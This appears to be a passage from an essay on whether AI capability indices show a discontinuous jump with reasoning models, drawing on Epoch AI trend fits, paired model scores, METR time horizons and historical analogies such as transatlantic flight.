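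In an April 2026 report, Epoch AI tested eight kinds of curve by fitting each to early data and checking how well it predicted later results. On three of four measures, separate lines for models with and without reasoning training predicted best. Those lines showed a one-off jump for reasoning models, followed by progress two to three times as fast. But several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well, so these tests don't prove there was a jump.

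If the separate lines are right, the main effect was on the rate of growth, as with the printing press. By 9 June 2026 the line for reasoning models had reached about 162, while the other line would have reached about 144. The initial jump accounts for less than 5 points of that 18-point gap. But the index plots progress against time, so the steeper line doesn't show that the scaling exponent rose. Developers may simply have been spending more.

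### What else changed with reasoning models

Models began writing long chains of thought, developers made heavier use of reinforcement learning, and users spent more compute on each answer, all within a few months of one another. Epoch AI says its split between reasoning and non-reasoning models cannot cleanly separate these three changes.

People had been prompting models to write out their steps since at least 2022, but the break in the record came later, when developers trained models to use this channel much better. This fits Kulveit's example of the telephone wire and the modem. It also fits Pope's view if the training worked mainly by supplying more good examples of reasoning.

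Closely related models in Epoch AI's data can at least rule out some explanations.

| Model without a long reasoning phase | Score | Related reasoning model | Score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 133.1 | DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct (July 2025) | 139.0 | Qwen3-235B Thinking (July 2025) | 144.8 | 5.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (December 2024) | 135.2 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (January 2025) | 136.2 | 1.0 |

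DeepSeek built R1 on the same base model as V3, and estimates listed by Epoch AI put R1's total training compute less than 20% above V3's. A much larger training run therefore can't explain R1's gain of 6.6 points, which is about as large as o1-mini's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 90% intervals of the two scores don't overlap for the DeepSeek and Qwen pairs, but they do for the Gemini pair, so there may have been no real gain in that case.

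The differences within these pairs still reflect both the new training and the longer answers. To separate the two effects, researchers could limit a reasoning model to answers as short as its counterpart's, and give the counterpart as much compute per question as the reasoning model uses.

Progress also did not speed up on every test. On WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a single straight line fitted the scores best. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted conditions. A general improvement in reasoning should have sped up progress there too, so the steady trend would favour an explanation based on what developers trained models to do. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration.

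### Longer tasks show no jump at o1-preview

METR, a non-profit group that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Epoch AI's table of METR's results gives these figures:

| Model | Release | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes |
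| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 18.7 minutes |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 22.2 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, new version | October 2024 | 29.6 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39.2 minutes |

From GPT-4 to the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the time horizon doubled about every eight and a half months. At that rate, o1-preview was about three weeks behind trend, and six weeks later a model without o1's reasoning training overtook it. The same method therefore shows no jump in time horizon, although it puts o1-preview up to 1.7 years ahead on the index.

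Reasoning may still have affected performance on long tasks. METR's confidence interval for o1-preview runs from 12 to 41 minutes, which could hide a large gain or a loss. Epoch AI found that growth in time horizons sped up by about 40%, and dated the change to October 2024. Its later tests also favoured separate trend lines for reasoning models on this measure. Written reasoning may have helped with long tasks only after developers had trained models to combine it with tools, but METR's figures can't show whether this happened.

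Today, time horizons would be even less useful for spotting a jump. Globaia reports that METR measured a horizon of roughly 17 hours in April 2026, but that METR considers values above 16 hours less reliable. A sudden improvement beyond that level could go unnoticed until METR has longer tasks.

### How forecasters read the record

People who expect smooth progress can point to how few large jumps AI Impacts found and which kinds of measure they affected. Trends in a single product feature, such as ship size, averaged 4.6 substantial jumps each, compared with only 0.3 for trends closer to a product's main purpose, such as the amount of cotton a worker could clean in a day. If general ability is more like the second kind of trend, we should expect jumps on particular tests and smoother progress overall.

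Grace concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common. She also noticed that the rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the trends, and that in 14 of those at least one sharp change coincided with a jump. She called this a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds, a jump is a sign that faster progress may follow, as Epoch AI found with reasoning models.

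Yudkowsky and Soares expect jumps, but their view doesn't depend on a break in the index. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that a steady line on a graph often continues for another year or two, but says it is hard to know what will happen in the world when the line reaches a certain height. A score of 170 doesn't tell us whether a model can run a research project alone, so on this view even a perfectly straight record gives little reassurance.

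The history of flight shows how both sides can be right. Planes got faster gradually after 1903, but they had no effect on the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When Alcock and Brown did this in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Grace argues that people could have foreseen a similar jump with intercontinental missiles, because a missile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic and rockets were gaining speed faster than planes. Forecasters can predict such a jump if they know the threshold and track the ability that has to reach it, but for most AI abilities nobody knows the threshold.

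The index was close to its trend in the summer of 2026. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 in June, half a point above the trend line for reasoning models. By mid-August no listed model had beaten it, and the line had risen about 2 points above the record, which was still within the expected range. The line reaches 170 when extended to 1 January 2027, and Epoch AI's 90% interval for a record model released on that date is 166 to 176.

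A new acceleration could push the record above that range. Globaia reports that METR, in its October 2026 assessment of Anthropic, estimated that the company's progress had about doubled, based partly on Anthropic's own version of the index and newer unreleased models. METR added that the public had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. If the public record had risen at twice its trend rate since June, it would reach about 178 by the start of 2027. Pope named AI systems contributing to AI research as one of his two routes to fast progress, so a rise that large would not by itself show that a new channel had caused it.
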